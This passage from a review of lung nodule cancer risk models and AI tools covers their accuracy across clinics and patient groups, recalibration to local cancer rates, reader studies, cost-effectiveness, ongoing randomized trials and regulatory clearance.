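Patient selection probably explains much of the drop from the AUCs of around 0.9 seen in screening. The researchers excluded both nodules that looked clearly benign and large or fast-growing ones that were highly suspicious. This removed the cases that are easiest to classify, much as selection for biopsy does.

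Follow-up was also short, with a median of 588 days for patients without a cancer diagnosis, so some slow-growing cancers may have been counted as benign. Among patients with cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 489 days, which is longer than the period covered by the one-year risk score used in the main test of Sybil. Cancers diagnosed that late may not look like cancer on the first scan.

The researchers then used the Brock model's inputs to build five new models for these patients. The best, a logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.729. They concluded that it outperformed both existing models, but the evidence for this is weak. They tested it on only 30% of the patients, about 90 people, and the interval around its AUC, 0.597 to 0.861, easily includes the AUCs of Brock and Sybil. Picking the best of five results also tends to select one that is high partly by chance.

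### Sex, race and other patient groups

*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* compared Sybil, the Radboud network and the Brock model on 5,911 scans from 3,492 NLST participants. Cancer was present in 581 of the scans. The table gives the AUCs for several pairs of groups.

| Groups compared | Sybil | Radboud network | Brock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
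| White / Black participants | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| Body mass index of 25 or more / under 25 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.81 / 0.73 |
| Finished high school / did not | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.78 |

The clearest difference is Sybil's lower AUC for men (p < 0.001). At a threshold that cleared 90% of benign scans overall, Sybil detected 66% of cancers in women and 53% in men. This is surprising because 58% of the people in its training data were men. Smoking history and work with hazardous materials did not explain the gap. It shrank to about four points when the researchers compared people of similar height, but only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches, which makes this comparison weak. Sybil uses the whole chest scan, from which it can estimate a person's sex and height. The Radboud network uses only the nodule and its surroundings, and its AUC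 was the same for both sexes.

The p-values make these differences look more certain than they are. The researchers compared AUCs 21 times, so about one comparison would probably be significant by chance. They also treated repeated scans of the same person as independent. If the repeat scans added no information, the p-value for the gap in Sybil's performance between men and women would be roughly 0.01. Earlier tests of Sybil on other patients found no such gap, so it may not appear in every screening program.

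The most worrying result is that, at the same 90% threshold, the Radboud network caught 69% of cancers in White participants but only 39% (11 of 28) in Black participants. This gap rests on very few scans. Sixteen of the 28 came from people with high blood pressure, and the network caught the cancer in only three of those. It caught eight of the other 12 (67%), about the same rate as for White participants. High blood pressure is unlikely to hide a cancer on a CT scan, so a handful of unusual patients may account for the gap. Researchers need to test the network on many more Black patients to find out.

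In September 2025, ecancer's *Study validates AI lung cancer risk model Sybil in predominantly Black population* reported that Sybil performed strongly at a Chicago hospital that serves many low-income patients. Mary Pasquinelli, one of the investigators, said in CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening risk prediction* that the data suggest Sybil is "race- and ethnicity-agnostic". The results are encouraging, but one Chicago study and a test in East Asia are not enough to support her conclusion.

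A model can have similar AUCs in two groups but produce more false positives in one of them. The Brock model's AUC was about the same for men and women, but its equation multiplies a woman's odds of cancer by 1.8. At a threshold that caught 90% of all cancers, it flagged 63% of the benign scans from women and 50% of those from men. Cancer was equally common in both sexes' scans, at about 10%, so the model's increase for women may be too large for NLST participants.

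All three models also raised more false alarms for people who had not finished high school. For the Brock model, this was because these people were older and had larger nodules, both of which it counts as risk factors. The researchers found no such explanation for the two networks.

### Training data, scanners and the definition of cancer

Networks trained on the NLST's heavy smokers may do worse on people who have never smoked. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* describes a network with an AUC of 0.895 on NLST patients held back from training, but 0.768 on 51 never-smokers in Los Angeles. Its AUC was also low on a public set of 70 cases (0.763), so smoking history can't be the only reason for the drop.

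More training scans from the NLST would probably not help much. The Radboud group retrained its network on smaller shares of its NLST nodules, according to RSNA's *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data*. The network did as well on Danish patients when trained on 80% of the nodules as when trained on all of them, and with 20% it still nearly matched 11 clinicians. Lead author Bogdan Obreja suggested spending resources on scans from different populations and scanners, and on rare or difficult cases.

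Scanners and scan settings change the image. In Li's data, the NLST scans had slices averaging 2.1 mm thick, while those from Vanderbilt's screening program averaged 0.8 mm. This difference might be one reason Sybil performed worse on the Vanderbilt scans, but nobody has tested it by reconstructing the same scans at both thicknesses. Contrast dye seems to matter less for Sybil. In the Texas study, its AUC was 0.65 with dye and 0.69 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

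Studies also count different things as cancer. For the mixed Vanderbilt group, Li's team used billing codes to count any cancer in the lung within three years, including cancer that had spread from other organs. In the incidental groups, they counted cancers confirmed by biopsy within two years. A network trained to find new lung cancers may give a metastasis a low score, which would count as a mistake in the mixed group.

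The time allowed for a diagnosis can change a model's AUC even when the scans and scores stay the same. In the three European screening trials, the Radboud network's AUC was highest when the researchers counted only cancers diagnosed within a year, so a score can look better in a study with a short cutoff than in one with a longer cutoff.

Studies differ so much that their average result is a poor guide to what one clinic can expect. AuntMinnie's *AI detects lung cancer nodules well but shows low specificity* reports on a meta-analysis of 21 external tests, which found a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 75%. The share of nodules that were cancer ranged from 5.7% to 91.5%, and more than 90% of the variation in results came from real differences between studies rather than chance.

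Li said in RSNA's *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models* that models need more than one external test, covering several institutions and different clinical settings. He also recommended fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on local patients) and image harmonization, which reduces the differences between images from different scanners. Recalibration alone would not fix a low AUC.

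A clinic could test a score on its own past patients, but it would need a lot of them. Measuring an AUC of about 0.85 to within 0.05 either way requires roughly 90 cancerous nodules, according to the Hanley and McNeil formula. If 5% of a clinic's nodules are cancerous, it would need about 1,800 nodules with known diagnoses.

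## Are the percentages right?

A score can rank nodules as well in a new clinic as in the old one and still give the wrong percentages. The percentages matter because doctors use them with guidelines to choose the next step. The American and British guidelines both call for more tests at a 25% risk, but at 4% they allow the patient to wait for another CT. If a score ranks nodules well but gives a 25% risk to nodules of which only 4% are cancer, patients will have PET scans and biopsies they don't need.

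The error also carries over into later steps. With the PET figures Godfrey and colleagues use, a bright scan multiplies the odds of cancer by about 3.9. A doctor who starts from 25% would reach 56%, not far below the American threshold for surgery, while one who starts from 4% would reach 14%.

### A network that ran five times too high

Dinnessen and colleagues checked whether the Radboud network's percentages were accurate for incidental nodules at a Dutch hospital. They had collected cancers from ten years but benign nodules from only two, so 12% of their nodules were cancer, a far higher share than doctors there would normally see. They therefore couldn't simply compare the percentages with their 408 diagnoses.

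To estimate the usual rate of cancer, the researchers used records from two Dutch hospitals, where 68 of 6,301 nodules measuring 5 to 15 mm (1.1%) were stage I lung cancers. They then simulated a clinic with the same rate by combining their 49 cancers with 4,406 benign nodules, drawn at random with repeats from the 359 they had. Each benign nodule therefore appears about 12 times on average.

The researchers sorted the nodules into ten bands by score and compared each band's average score with its cancer rate. The network's percentages were too high throughout. In the band with an average score of 25%, about 5% of nodules were cancerous. The higher bands are less informative because one held only eight nodules and no nodule scored above 70%.

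The size of the error depends heavily on the 1.1%. The table keeps the same nodules in the 25% band and changes only the overall ratio of cancers to benign nodules.

| Cancer rate in the whole group | Cancer rate among nodules scored about 25% |
|---|---|
| 1.1% (simulated clinic) | 5% |
| 5% (usual American figure for incidental nodules) | 20% |
| 7.8% (the network's training nodules) | 29% |
| 12% (the study's own nodules) | 39% |

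On the study's own nodules, the network would have seemed to underestimate the risk. At a clinic where 5% of nodules are cancer, its 25% would be only slightly too high. The 1.1% leaves out cancers beyond stage I, so the real overestimate was probably a little smaller than in the simulation. Reusing nodules adds uncertainty, because one benign nodule with an unusually high score counts about 12 times.

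The Brock model has the same problem in this simulated clinic. At its 10% threshold, it flagged 24 of the 49 cancers and about 350 of the 4,406 benign nodules (8%). Only about 6% of the flagged nodules would be cancer, although the model gave each a risk of at least 10%.

### Correcting for the cancer rate

A simple correction can remove much of this error. Among nodules with a particular score,

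odds of cancer = odds in the whole group × (share of cancers with that score / share of benign nodules with that score)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio used earlier to combine two scores. If cancers look the same in both places, and benign nodules do too, the ratio is the same in both places. Only the odds in the whole group change, so

new odds = old odds × (odds in the clinic / odds in the training group)

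Venkadesh and colleagues trained the network on 1,249 malignant and 14,828 benign nodules, so the odds of malignancy in the training data were about 1 to 12. In the simulated clinic, the odds are about 1 to 90, lower by a factor of 7.6. A score of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333. Dividing by 7.6 to adjust for this difference gives odds of 0.044, a risk of about 4%, which is close to the 5% that Dinnessen and colleagues found.

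| Network's output | Corrected risk if 1.1% of nodules are cancer | Corrected risk if 5% are cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| 25% | 4% | 17% |
| 50% | 12% | 38% |
| 70% | 24% | 59% |

In the simulated clinic, an output of about 46% means a real risk of 10%. The 17% threshold that Dinnessen and colleagues used to match Brock's specificity corresponds to a corrected risk of under 3%.

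The correction assumes that the network's output reflects the cancer rate in its training nodules. This is usually true of a network trained with the error measure described earlier, which is lowest when the outputs match the actual rates. But developers sometimes show a network extra copies of the rare cancers. If this had made half of the training examples cancers, a 25% output would correct to 0.4% in the simulated clinic, far below the 5% observed. The observed 5% implies a training rate of 6.6%, close to the actual 7.8%.

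According to the network's public page, Grand Challenge's *Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Prediction*, the software gives both a raw and a recalibrated output, but Dinnessen and colleagues do not specify which they used. The page also advises against using the network outside screening without further evaluation.

Dinnessen and colleagues offer another explanation for the overestimate. In ordinary practice, a large nodule is often an infection, so its appearance is a less reliable sign of cancer than in screening. That may be true, but the lower cancer rate is enough to explain the error in the 25% band.

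The correction also works for the LCP score in Heidelberg. The product's chart assumes that 30% of nodules are cancer, but only 25% of the 422 Heidelberg nodules were. There were 105 cancers, and the chart predicts about 115 without the correction and 106 with it.

### Where the correction fails

The Brock model's developers found cancer in 5.5% of their participants, while 57% of the biopsied nodules that Heideman and colleagues studied were cancer. Adjusting a Brock estimate for this difference multiplies the odds of cancer by about 23, so an estimate of 10% would become 72%. The starting rate is debatable, because Brock estimates the risk for each nodule, and only about 1.5% of the nodules in its development group were cancer. Starting from 1.5%, the 10% estimate would become 91%.

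The corrected figures don't fit the biopsied nodules. After the milder correction, every nodule that Brock had rated above 65% would have a risk of about 98% or more, but only 83% of them were cancer. The correction accounts for the different proportion of cancers among biopsied nodules, but it assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same. The ratio changes because, as described earlier, the benign nodules that are biopsied resemble cancers.

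The correction can also count the same difference twice. The Mayo model gave the 65-year-old with a smooth 15 mm nodule a 31% risk, and 23% of its original patients had cancer. For a clinic with a 5% rate, the correction lowers the 31% to 7%. But the clinic's rate is lower partly because CT finds many small nodules, and the Mayo formula already gives small nodules a lower risk. A 15 mm nodule doesn't become less suspicious because the clinic also sees many 5 mm ones. If nodule size explains part of the difference in cancer rates, this patient's risk is somewhere between 7% and 31%.

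In the German LUSI screening trial, the Mayo model's average estimate was 7.2%, but the cancer rate was 1.1%. Correcting for the drop in cancer rate, from 23% in the model's development data to 1.1% in the trial, would lower the average estimate to roughly 0.3%, which is too low. No single correction factor could fix the model, because its estimates were more than 100 times too high for nodules under 5 mm but only about 1.4 times too high for those over 10 mm.

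The Radboud network was less exposed to this problem in the Dutch clinic because the nodules there were closer in size to the ones it was trained on. The clinic's nodules had a median size of 6.6 mm, and the training nodules averaged 8 mm.

### The best ranking or the best percentages

Pena and colleagues (2024; journal issue dated 2026) compared four risk formulas in 1,518 patients in Nashville, 72.3% of whom had cancer. The patients had nodules of 6 to 30 mm and came to a university hospital or a veterans' hospital between 2002 and 2021. The Mayo model was best at ranking cancerous nodules above benign ones, with an AUC of 0.74. The Peking University model, developed on Chinese patients, was worst at this, but its percentages matched the actual risk best.

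In *Is This Calculator Broken?*, an editorial about the study, Fernandes and Bade (2025) point out that 53% of the patients used to develop the Peking model had cancer, as did 54% of those used for the VA model. Both models therefore start from a high baseline risk, which suits a clinic where most nodules are cancer. Cancer was much rarer among the patients used to develop the Mayo and Brock models, which were both poorly calibrated in Nashville.

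The same editorial reports that, at the American thresholds, the Peking model placed every cancer above 5% and 80.8% of cancers above 65%, while Brock had a specificity of 98% at 65%. These results depend on calibration as well as ranking. A model that ranks nodules poorly will still put few cancers below 5% if its percentages are generally high, and few benign nodules above 65% if they are generally low.

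The Peking model's good calibration also doesn't hold in screening. Schroeder and colleagues ran it on NLST patients, 9% of whom had cancer, and it gave half of the patients with benign nodules a predicted risk above 46%.

Fernandes and Bade advise doctors to choose a model developed on patients like their own. They suggest the VA or Peking model for specialist clinics that see mostly cancers, and Mayo or Brock for community practices. This is sensible for doctors without local data. A clinic with data has a better option, because refitting can correct Mayo's percentages, whereas improving the Peking model's ranking of patients requires new information or new weights. Good calibration alone is not enough, since giving every patient in Nashville the same 72% risk would be well calibrated but would not distinguish cancers from benign nodules.

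Two models can be wrong in opposite directions for the same group of patients. *Comparing modalities for risk assessment in patients with pulmonary lesions* reports on the American registry of patients whose bronchoscopy had failed to give a diagnosis. Among patients the VA model rated as high risk (over 60%), fewer had cancer than predicted. Among those the Mayo model rated as intermediate risk (10% to 40%), more had cancer than predicted, at least after the researchers excluded patients who still had no diagnosis. A clinic therefore can't apply one model's correction to another, even for its own patients.

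### Refitting a model on local patients

The simplest way to refit a formula is to change its intercept, the constant in the sum x, until the average prediction equals the local cancer rate. Like the prevalence correction, this multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, but the factor is based on the model's errors on local patients, so a difference in nodule size isn't counted twice.

A clinic can also fit a slope, which multiplies x before adding the new intercept:

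new x = a + b × old x

If b is less than 1, the predictions move closer together, which is appropriate for a group of similar-looking nodules. Platt scaling, the method used to recalibrate the Radboud network's output, applies the same idea to a network's score.

*Efficiency of pulmonary nodule risk scoring systems in Turkish population* (2024) lists the average Brock estimates by nodule size for 351 nodules, 64% of them cancer. These averages can be used to work out roughly what each method would do.

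| | 10 mm or less | 11 to 20 mm | 21 to 30 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brock as published | 5% | 22% | 41% |
| After the prevalence correction | 62% | 90% | 96% |
| With a new intercept | 26% | 65% | 82% |
| With a new intercept and slope | 48% | 66% | 75% |
| Actual cancer rate | 48% | 64% | 75% |

The published Brock model's percentages are far too low, and the prevalence-corrected ones are far too high. With a new intercept, the total is right, but the differences in risk between nodule sizes are too large. A slope of about 0.45 fits best, which means that the differences in risk between these nodules, on the model's scale, are less than half as large as Brock predicts. This slope is calculated from the smallest and largest size groups, so only the middle column tests it. A proper fit would use each nodule's own score.

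Isotonic regression sorts nodules by score and uses the local cancer rate at each level as the predicted risk, without assuming a straight line. Where the rate would fall as the score rises, it merges neighboring levels. For example, if four groups of ten nodules, from lowest to highest score, have cancer rates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%, the method merges the middle two and gives both 25%. It can correct errors of almost any shape, provided that higher scores still mean higher risk, but it also follows chance variation more closely than a straight line does.

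The most thorough way to correct the percentages is to change the model's weights. Winter (2019) did this for the Brock model on NLST data, where it had an AUC of 0.905 but overestimated the risk of cancer. New weights for emphysema, spiculation and the number of nodules improved the calibration, but the AUC rose only to 0.912. Brock was built for screening and had been well calibrated on the first LUSI scans, so even a model used in its intended setting may need refitting.

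A specialist clinic without enough patients of its own could start from the model that Heideman and colleagues point to. *The Thoracic Research Evaluation and Treatment 2.0 Model* (Shipe, Welty and colleagues, 2023) describes its latest version, which is designed to work when some inputs are missing, as they were for two-thirds of the patients. The paper reports better calibration than the Mayo, Herder and Brock models and an AUC of 0.85, against 0.68 to 0.73 for the other three.

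### Moving the threshold instead

A clinic can also keep the percentages as they are and change the threshold at which it acts. *Post-imaging pulmonary nodule mathematical prediction models* describes a web tool that sets local thresholds for four formulas, tested on 317 people with solid nodules, 80 of whom had cancer. Schroeder and colleagues later used the tool on data from the NLST.

The published thresholds did badly there. Mayo's 3% threshold flagged essentially every patient, and Brock's 12% threshold missed 37% of the cancers. The researchers' own thresholds, described earlier, were meant to catch 95% of cancers. Only 23 of the 270 patients used to set them had cancer, so the sensitivity could be 96% (one cancer missed) or 91% (two missed), but not exactly 95%.

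The Peking model was the only one of the four to exceed the target in the test patients. At a threshold of 21%, it caught 99% of cancers, but only 16% of benign nodules scored below the threshold. A sensitivity target of 90% was less stable, with Brock catching 70% of cancers in the test patients and Mayo 79%.

Even a stable local threshold supports only one decision, such as whether to rescan or investigate, and a clinic would need another threshold for surgery. It doesn't give a patient's chance of cancer, and a doctor can't update the uncorrected percentage with a PET result.

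### How many local cancers each method needs

The prevalence correction needs only the local cancer rate, which a hospital may be able to get from its cancer registry without scoring any old scans. The other methods need local nodules with both a score and a known diagnosis, and the number of cancers among them matters most. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for a score with an AUC of 0.80 in a clinic where 5% of nodules are cancer.

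| What the clinic estimates | With 20 cancers (400 nodules) | With 100 cancers (2,000 nodules) |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | Odds correct to within a factor of 1.6 | Within a factor of 1.2 |
| New slope, if the true value is 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold meant to catch 95% | Within about 10 points | Within about 4 points |

Isotonic regression needs more cancers, because it estimates the rate at each level only from the nodules at that level. If five of the 100 nodules at a level are cancer, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%, a range that includes both guidelines' lower thresholds. A common rule of thumb for fitting new weights is at least ten cancers per weight, or about 100 for the full Brock model.

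Li's team tried isotonic regression on the eight models in their comparison, using ten-fold cross-validation within each patient group. It improved calibration for most models in the NLST group, the incidental groups and the biopsied group. In two other Vanderbilt groups, calibration stayed poor or got worse.

The researchers attribute those failures to imbalance, meaning that patients with cancer were greatly outnumbered by those without it. That fits the screening group, where 24 of 882 patients (2.7%) had cancer. It fits the mixed group less well, because 37 of its 219 patients (17%) had cancer, the same rate as in the NLST group, where refitting helped. But the NLST group had 149 patients with cancer, and every group that improved had at least 48. A small number of cancers therefore explains the pattern better than a low cancer rate does, though two groups are too few to settle it.

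An ordinary clinic that sees mostly incidental nodules would have the same shortage of cancers. With 20 cancers, it could fit a new intercept and roughly estimate the slope, but isotonic regression would mostly fit noise. It could combine its data with other hospitals' data, as long as their patients and referral habits were similar.

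## Do the scores change what happens to patients?

An accurate estimate of cancer risk helps a patient only if it changes what the doctor does. Some critics argue that no score, whether it comes from a formula, an AI model or both, should guide biopsy decisions until randomized trials show that patients benefit.

Clinical risk formulas don't reliably beat doctors' own judgment, according to *Radiomics and artificial intelligence for risk stratification of pulmonary nodules*, a review by Roger Kim of the University of Pennsylvania. In the American registry of failed bronchoscopies, for example, doctors' estimates had an AUC of 0.66, close to the formulas' 0.68 to 0.71. In a survey that Kim cites, only 18% of thoracic surgeons and 31% of pulmonologists regularly used any risk model. Gupta and colleagues report that most doctors rely on their overall impression of the patient.

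A score can also mislead doctors. Kim cites a 2003 experiment in which trainee doctors reading electrocardiograms made more mistakes when they saw an incorrect computer interpretation than when they saw none. In another study, computer assistance made the most skilled readers of mammograms less accurate. With a lung nodule, a falsely low score might lead a doctor to monitor a cancer they would otherwise have biopsied. The known benefit is small by comparison, since the combined model in Vanderbilt University's stress test moved only eight benign nodules to low risk.

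A supporter of scores can reply that doctors' unaided judgment never had to pass such a trial and has clear faults. Up to 45% of people who have a lung nodule biopsied turn out to have a benign one. Doctors often don't write down a numerical estimate, which makes it hard to check their judgment later. These points are a good reason to let doctors see a score alongside everything else they know, but a weaker reason to cancel a biopsy because of one.

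### Twelve doctors with and without the LCP score

In June and July 2020, six radiologists and six pulmonologists each read the same 300 CT scans for a study reported in *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Assessment of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Detected with CT* (Kim, Oke and colleagues, 2022). The scans came from the NLST and from hospitals in the United States and Britain. Each had one nodule of interest, 5 to 30 mm across, and half of the nodules were cancer. The doctors estimated the risk of cancer and chose one of six actions, from doing nothing to surgery. They then saw the software's LCP score, from 1 to 10, and could revise both answers.

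| | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity at 5% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| Specificity at 5% | 37.4% | 42.3% |
| Sensitivity at 65% | 52.6% | 63.1% |
| Specificity at 65% | 87.3% | 89.9% |

All 12 doctors ranked the nodules better with the score. Of their 1,800 assessments of cancers, 107 fell below the 5% threshold without the score and 38 with it.

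The doctors also agreed with one another more often. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It rose from 0.35 to 0.58 for risk groups, but only from 0.44 to 0.52 for what to do next. People who see the same number tend to give similar estimates even if the number is wrong, so closer agreement is not evidence of better decisions. The smaller rise for actions may reflect differences in how much risk doctors accept. In Kim's review, one hypothetical doctor biopsies any nodule with a risk above 10%, while another waits until the risk exceeds 20% or 30%.

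A 2023 analysis of the same readings, summarized in Kim's review, measured how often the doctors chose the right action. This was defined as surgery, biopsy or immediate imaging such as a PET scan for a cancer, and follow-up imaging for a benign nodule. With the score, the share of right choices rose more for cancers (from 72% to 81%) than for benign nodules (from 87% to 89%).

The balance would be different in ordinary practice, where most nodules are benign. If the same rates held for 1,000 nodules, 50 of them cancer, doctors would act promptly on four or five more cancers and send about 19 fewer benign nodules for further tests.

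The score could probably improve the doctors' answers more easily in this experiment than in a clinic, because the doctors didn't know the patients' ages, smoking histories or earlier cancers. Without those details, they also couldn't have calculated a Mayo or Brock risk for comparison. They revised their answers immediately after the first look, and no group took a second look without the score, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about the nodule twice. Optellum paid for the study, although researchers who were neither its employees nor its consultants analyzed the data.

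### A newer test with a four-week gap

In *DeepFAN, a transformer-based deep learning model for human-artificial intelligence collaborative assessment*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the second look. They tested DeepFAN, a Chinese network, with 12 radiologists who had one to five years of experience. Half first read the scans alone and half with the AI, and the groups swapped four weeks later.

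The scans came from 400 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Surgeons had removed all 463 nodules, so a pathologist had examined every one, and 241 were malignant. DeepFAN gave the radiologists only a label, "benign" or "malignant", with no percentage.

| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with DeepFAN | DeepFAN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 69.3% | 76.9% | 95.0% |
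| Specificity | 60.5% | 73.1% | 85.1% |

DeepFAN helped the radiologists, but they did much worse with its help than it did alone. If they had copied its labels, they would have caught 18 more of every 100 cancers and raised 12 fewer false alarms for every 100 benign nodules. They had little reason to copy them, because the researchers had not told them how accurate DeepFAN was. A network's high AUC is therefore a poor predictor of how well doctors will do with its help.

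With AI, the radiologists corrected 43% of their false alarms and 41% of their missed cancers. If they had changed nothing else, their false alarm rate would have fallen from 40% to 23%, and their rate of missed cancers from 31% to 18%. The actual rates were 27% and 23%, so they must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one for about 4% of benign nodules and 5% of cancers. Wrong labels from DeepFAN may explain some of these new mistakes. Others may be ordinary variation, since people don't always give the same answer four weeks apart.

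DeepFAN's AUC of 0.95 is far above the LCP score's 0.67 on biopsied nodules in Nashville, even though doctors had selected both sets of nodules for an invasive procedure. The two figures are hard to compare. DeepFAN's developers had trained it on nodules with a tissue diagnosis from other Chinese hospitals, so its test nodules were more like its training data than the LCP score's were. The mix of nodules may also have raised DeepFAN's AUC, because the model relied heavily on density. Its odds of calling a nodule malignant were about 30 times as high for part-solid nodules as for solid ones.

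Zhu and colleagues tested only junior radiologists and did not ask them what they would do next for the patient. In Chinese hospitals, a senior colleague reviews a junior radiologist's reading, so the study can't show whether the AI would improve the final report. Some of the researchers work for Deepwise, the company that makes DeepFAN.

### Would the score be worth its price?

Godfrey and colleagues used a computer model to estimate what the LCP score would cost and how much longer patients would live. They compared doctors who see the score with doctors who don't. The typical patient in the model is 60 years old, is fit for surgery and has an 11 mm nodule found by chance. The model sorts patients into risk groups at rates taken from the 12-doctor study. Godfrey and colleagues assumed that everyone then receives the care the American guideline recommends.

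With the score, patients lived about nine days longer on average (0.03 years after rounding), and their care cost $114 more. That is $4,485 for each year of life gained, far below the $100,000 that the researchers treated as good value. Many patients gain nothing, while a few gain years. The total gain is roughly what would result if two people in every 1,000 had their cancers treated at stage I instead of stage IV.

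The score costs $650 in the model, so savings elsewhere must cover $536 of that. Much of the saving could come from a few patients. Drugs for one stage IV cancer cost about $421,000, so preventing one such case among 1,000 patients would save about $420 per patient.

The result depends most on what share of the nodules are cancer. The cost of $4,485 for each year of life applies when the share is 65%, as in a specialist clinic. At 15%, the cost is about $50,000, and below 5% it exceeds $100,000. Godfrey and colleagues also report that only 12% to 15% of incidental nodules larger than 1 cm are cancer, so $50,000 is a better guide than $4,485 for an 11 mm nodule outside a specialist clinic. They put the cancer rate among incidental nodules of all sizes at only 3%, which means a cost above $100,000. Even at the usual American estimate of 5%, the cost is about $100,000.

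Even in a specialist clinic, $4,485 is probably too optimistic. The 65% cancer rate comes from specialist clinics, but the estimate of the score's benefit comes from the 12-doctor study, which included many nodules from screening and other ordinary scans. Nodules in specialist clinics are harder to tell apart, and the LCP score ranked them much less well once doctors had chosen them for biopsy. In the model's inputs, the score also raises the share of cancers rated high risk by 13 points, slightly more than the 10.5 points in the published study.

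The score's value also depends on how well doctors do without it. In the model, doctors rate 47% of cancers as high risk when working alone and 60% when using the score. If they rated more than 65% that way on their own, the score would cost over $100,000 for each year of life gained. But that calculation keeps the figure with the score at 60%, and doctors who are better on their own would presumably also be better with the score. When the researchers varied all the uncertain inputs together, the score was good value in 71% of the runs.

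All of these figures assume that doctors change a patient's care when the risk group changes, but many patients don't receive the care that guidelines recommend. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate estimate doesn't help patients if their care stays the same. The model also leaves out the price of a hospital's software contract and doesn't include a group of doctors using a formula. If the free Mayo formula produced part of the same benefit, paying for AI would add less.

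### Two randomized trials

Two American trials are testing whether the LCP score changes care. Vanderbilt leads one, SPOT IT, described in *Assessing a biomarker platform for stratifying indeterminate pulmonary nodules* (Antic, Barón and colleagues, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania runs the other. Both randomly assign patients to usual care with or without the score. The table combines the SPOT IT protocol with registry records copied by Syfrah (2024) and by PlainTrial and ClinicalTrialsFind, both under the title *Assessment of a Radiomics-based Computer-Aided Diagnosis Tool for Pulmonary nodulES*.

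| | SPOT IT | Penn trial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2024 | January 2024 |
| Planned size | About 400 patients | 300 patients |
| Sites | Five, in Tennessee, Missouri and Colorado | Three, in Philadelphia |
| Nodules | 8 to 30 mm | 8 to 30 mm |
| Success for a benign nodule | Follow-up scans | Follow-up scans |
| Success for a cancer | PET scan, biopsy, surgery or radiation | Biopsy or treatment |
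| Last data due for the main outcome | January 2027 | December 2026 |

Neither trial has results yet. SPOT IT had stopped recruiting by March 2026, while the Penn trial was still recruiting in August.

The trials may be too small to detect a realistic benefit. In the 12-doctor study, the score raised the share of right choices by about four percentage points. If doctors make the right choice for 80% of patients under usual care, a trial of 400 people has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 90%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 84%, a trial would need about 2,900 people. A result that is not statistically significant would therefore not rule out a small benefit.

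A positive result would also need careful interpretation, because the main outcome counts both acting on cancers and watching benign nodules as successes. Suppose each group in a trial has 120 cancers and 80 benign nodules. Under usual care, doctors act on 100 of the cancers and watch 50 of the benign nodules, so they make the right choice for 150 of 200 nodules, or 75%. With the score, they act on 115 cancers but watch only 43 benign nodules. The success rate rises to 79%, yet seven more people with benign nodules have further tests. That might be worthwhile, but it would not reduce unnecessary biopsies. SPOT IT will also separately measure invasive procedures for benign nodules and the time it takes to diagnose cancers.

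In the Penn trial, a nodule counts as benign if it stays the same size for 12 months, half the usual two years. Some slow-growing cancers could meet that criterion, and monitoring them would then count as a success.

Neither trial can show whether the AI score is better than a formula, because neither has a group whose doctors receive a calculated Mayo or Brock risk. Doctors giving usual care can calculate one themselves, but the survey suggests that most won't. If patients in the AI group receive better care, the reason may be the information in the scan, or it may be that any risk estimate shown to a busy doctor would have helped, including one from a free formula. A third group with a calculated formula risk would separate these explanations, and a fourth with a combined model would show whether using both is better still. If the scores really differed by only about four points, each group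 would need roughly 1,400 patients.

The SPOT IT investigators describe their trial as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" step toward showing that the score is useful, according to the objectives listed in PaidTrials' *Biomarker Platform (Virtual Nodule Clinic) for the Management of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules* (2025). They also want to build a framework for larger trials.

Vanderbilt researchers also plan a randomized trial of a combined model, according to FindATrial's *Blood test and imaging to guide care for unclear lung nodules*. The model uses the blood marker CYFRA 21-1, scan measurements and clinical facts. The trial would enroll 440 people with an estimated risk of 10% to 70% and compare how many have invasive procedures and how quickly they get a diagnosis. Because the comparison is again with usual care, the trial could show that the combined model helps, but not whether the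 blood test or the scan measurements add anything to it.

The British study DOLCE comes closer to comparing AI with a formula. *Determining the impact of an artificial intelligence tool on the management* describes a plan to follow 2,000 patients at 12 hospitals and compare standard care with care guided by the LCP score. The British guideline recommends risk formulas, so standard care should often include one. The main outcome is how many people with benign nodules, and how many with cancer, leave follow-up straight after the first scan. But DOLCE is observational and doesn't change anyone's treatment, so it can't show whether doctors would follow the score.

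### What regulators and guidelines allow

Companies can sell these products before such trials finish. The LCP score reached the American market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company doesn't have to show that patients live longer or have fewer biopsies. The score also received the European Union's CE mark in 2022. China's regulator has approved DeepFAN as a Class III device, the category for the highest-risk products, according to the website of Peking Union Medical College Hospital.

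The newest FDA clearance is for a different kind of tool, Qure.ai's qCT Lung, which Hall reported in November 2026 in *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software for Lung Nodule and Coronary Artery*. It finds nodules as small as 4 mm, measures their diameter and volume, and describes their texture, calcium and spiculation. Hall does not mention a cancer score. A doctor could enter its measurements into the Brock formula, but when Long and colleagues tested an earlier use of qCT this way, the resulting scores ranked patients no better than scores based on radiologists' descriptions.

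Qure.ai says that American hospitals can bill Medicare for qCT Lung under codes 0721T and 0722T. Godfrey and colleagues use 0721T for the LCP score. Medicare may therefore pay for software that describes a nodule and software that estimates its cancer risk under the same code, even though the evidence for one is of little use in judging the other.

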